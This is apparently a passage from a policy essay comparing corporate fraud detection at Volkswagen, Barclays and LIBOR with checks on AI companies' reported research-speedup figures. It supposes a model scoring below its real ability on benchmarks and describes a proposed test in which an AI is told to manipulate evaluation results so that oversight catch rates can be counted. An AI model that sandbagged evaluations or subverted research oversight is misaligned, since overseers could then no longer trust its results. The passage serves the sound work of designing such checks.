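A speedup figure based on benchmarks has the same weakness. On an index that used to rise by 15.5 points a year, a year of doubled progress would add 31 points. If the newest model scored two points below its real ability, the measured rise would be 29 points and the calculated speedup would be 1.87 instead of 2. The company would publish the low figure in good faith, and an investigator who read every message its staff had sent would find nothing wrong. This example is hypothetical and does not show that any published index is too low. But such an error would have no counterpart at Barclays or Volkswagen, where the people who produced the false figures could eventually explain them.

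AI models also help to analyse the evidence. Kwa says that Claude, not a second person, checked the mathematics in his note on Anthropic's productivity, so an Anthropic product reviewed an outside estimate of how useful Anthropic's products are. METR also used Anthropic's models for data analysis. This does not suggest that the results are wrong, and a person can repeat a short calculation. But the analysis becomes harder to repeat as models take on longer tasks, and Anthropic's staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

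An evaluator could repeat part of the analysis by hand or with another developer's model, although models from different companies may share the same faults. Chan and colleagues suggest a more direct check, in which a company instructs an AI system to subvert the company's research process, for instance by manipulating evaluation results, and counts how often its oversight catches the attempt. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted manipulations, the company would know that its checks miss about one in ten manipulations of that kind, but not how often a model attempts them without instructions.

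### Harm before punishment

Regulators could punish Volkswagen nine years after its engineers chose to cheat, because the company and the courts still existed. A false speedup figure could matter much sooner. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He presents this as one possibility among several, since bottlenecks could appear or the estimates could be wrong. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, an investigation as slow as the one into LIBOR would come too late.

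Delay also weakens the deterrent. If a company values money a year from now at 15% less than money today, a certain fine of $1 billion in six years deters it about as much as a fine of $380 million today. If there is also a 30% chance that a catastrophe or another upheaval will prevent anyone from collecting the fine, the figure falls to about $260 million. The problem Colliard describes in banks, which cannot pay a penalty after the catastrophe that exposes them, also applies here. In this case, the catastrophe might also harm the public and the institutions that would impose the penalty.

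On the other hand, the people who run an AI company would also suffer in such a disaster, whereas Volkswagen's managers bore very little of the harm from their cars' exhaust. AI company leaders therefore have a strong reason to want an accurate figure for their own use, but less reason to publish it, especially if they believe a less careful competitor would overtake them during a pause.

### Which lessons carry over

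AI research has no good substitute for the road tests used to check carmakers' figures. Looking for reported figures that bunch around a threshold is unlikely to help much, and neither is threatening a fine far in the future. Evidence of intent is still worth seeking, but failing to find any doesn't show that the figure is right.

The practices in the table that sped up detection transfer better. A dated plan is useful even if the quantity being estimated is hypothetical. When it reports, the company can also give an evaluator material for comparison: its private central estimate and range, the results of every method it tried, and the dates its staff began using each model. The evaluator could then spot a one-sided set of choices within weeks.

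Random repeat checks are also useful for AI research, but less so, because two honest teams can disagree far more about a speedup than about how much smoke a chimney emits.
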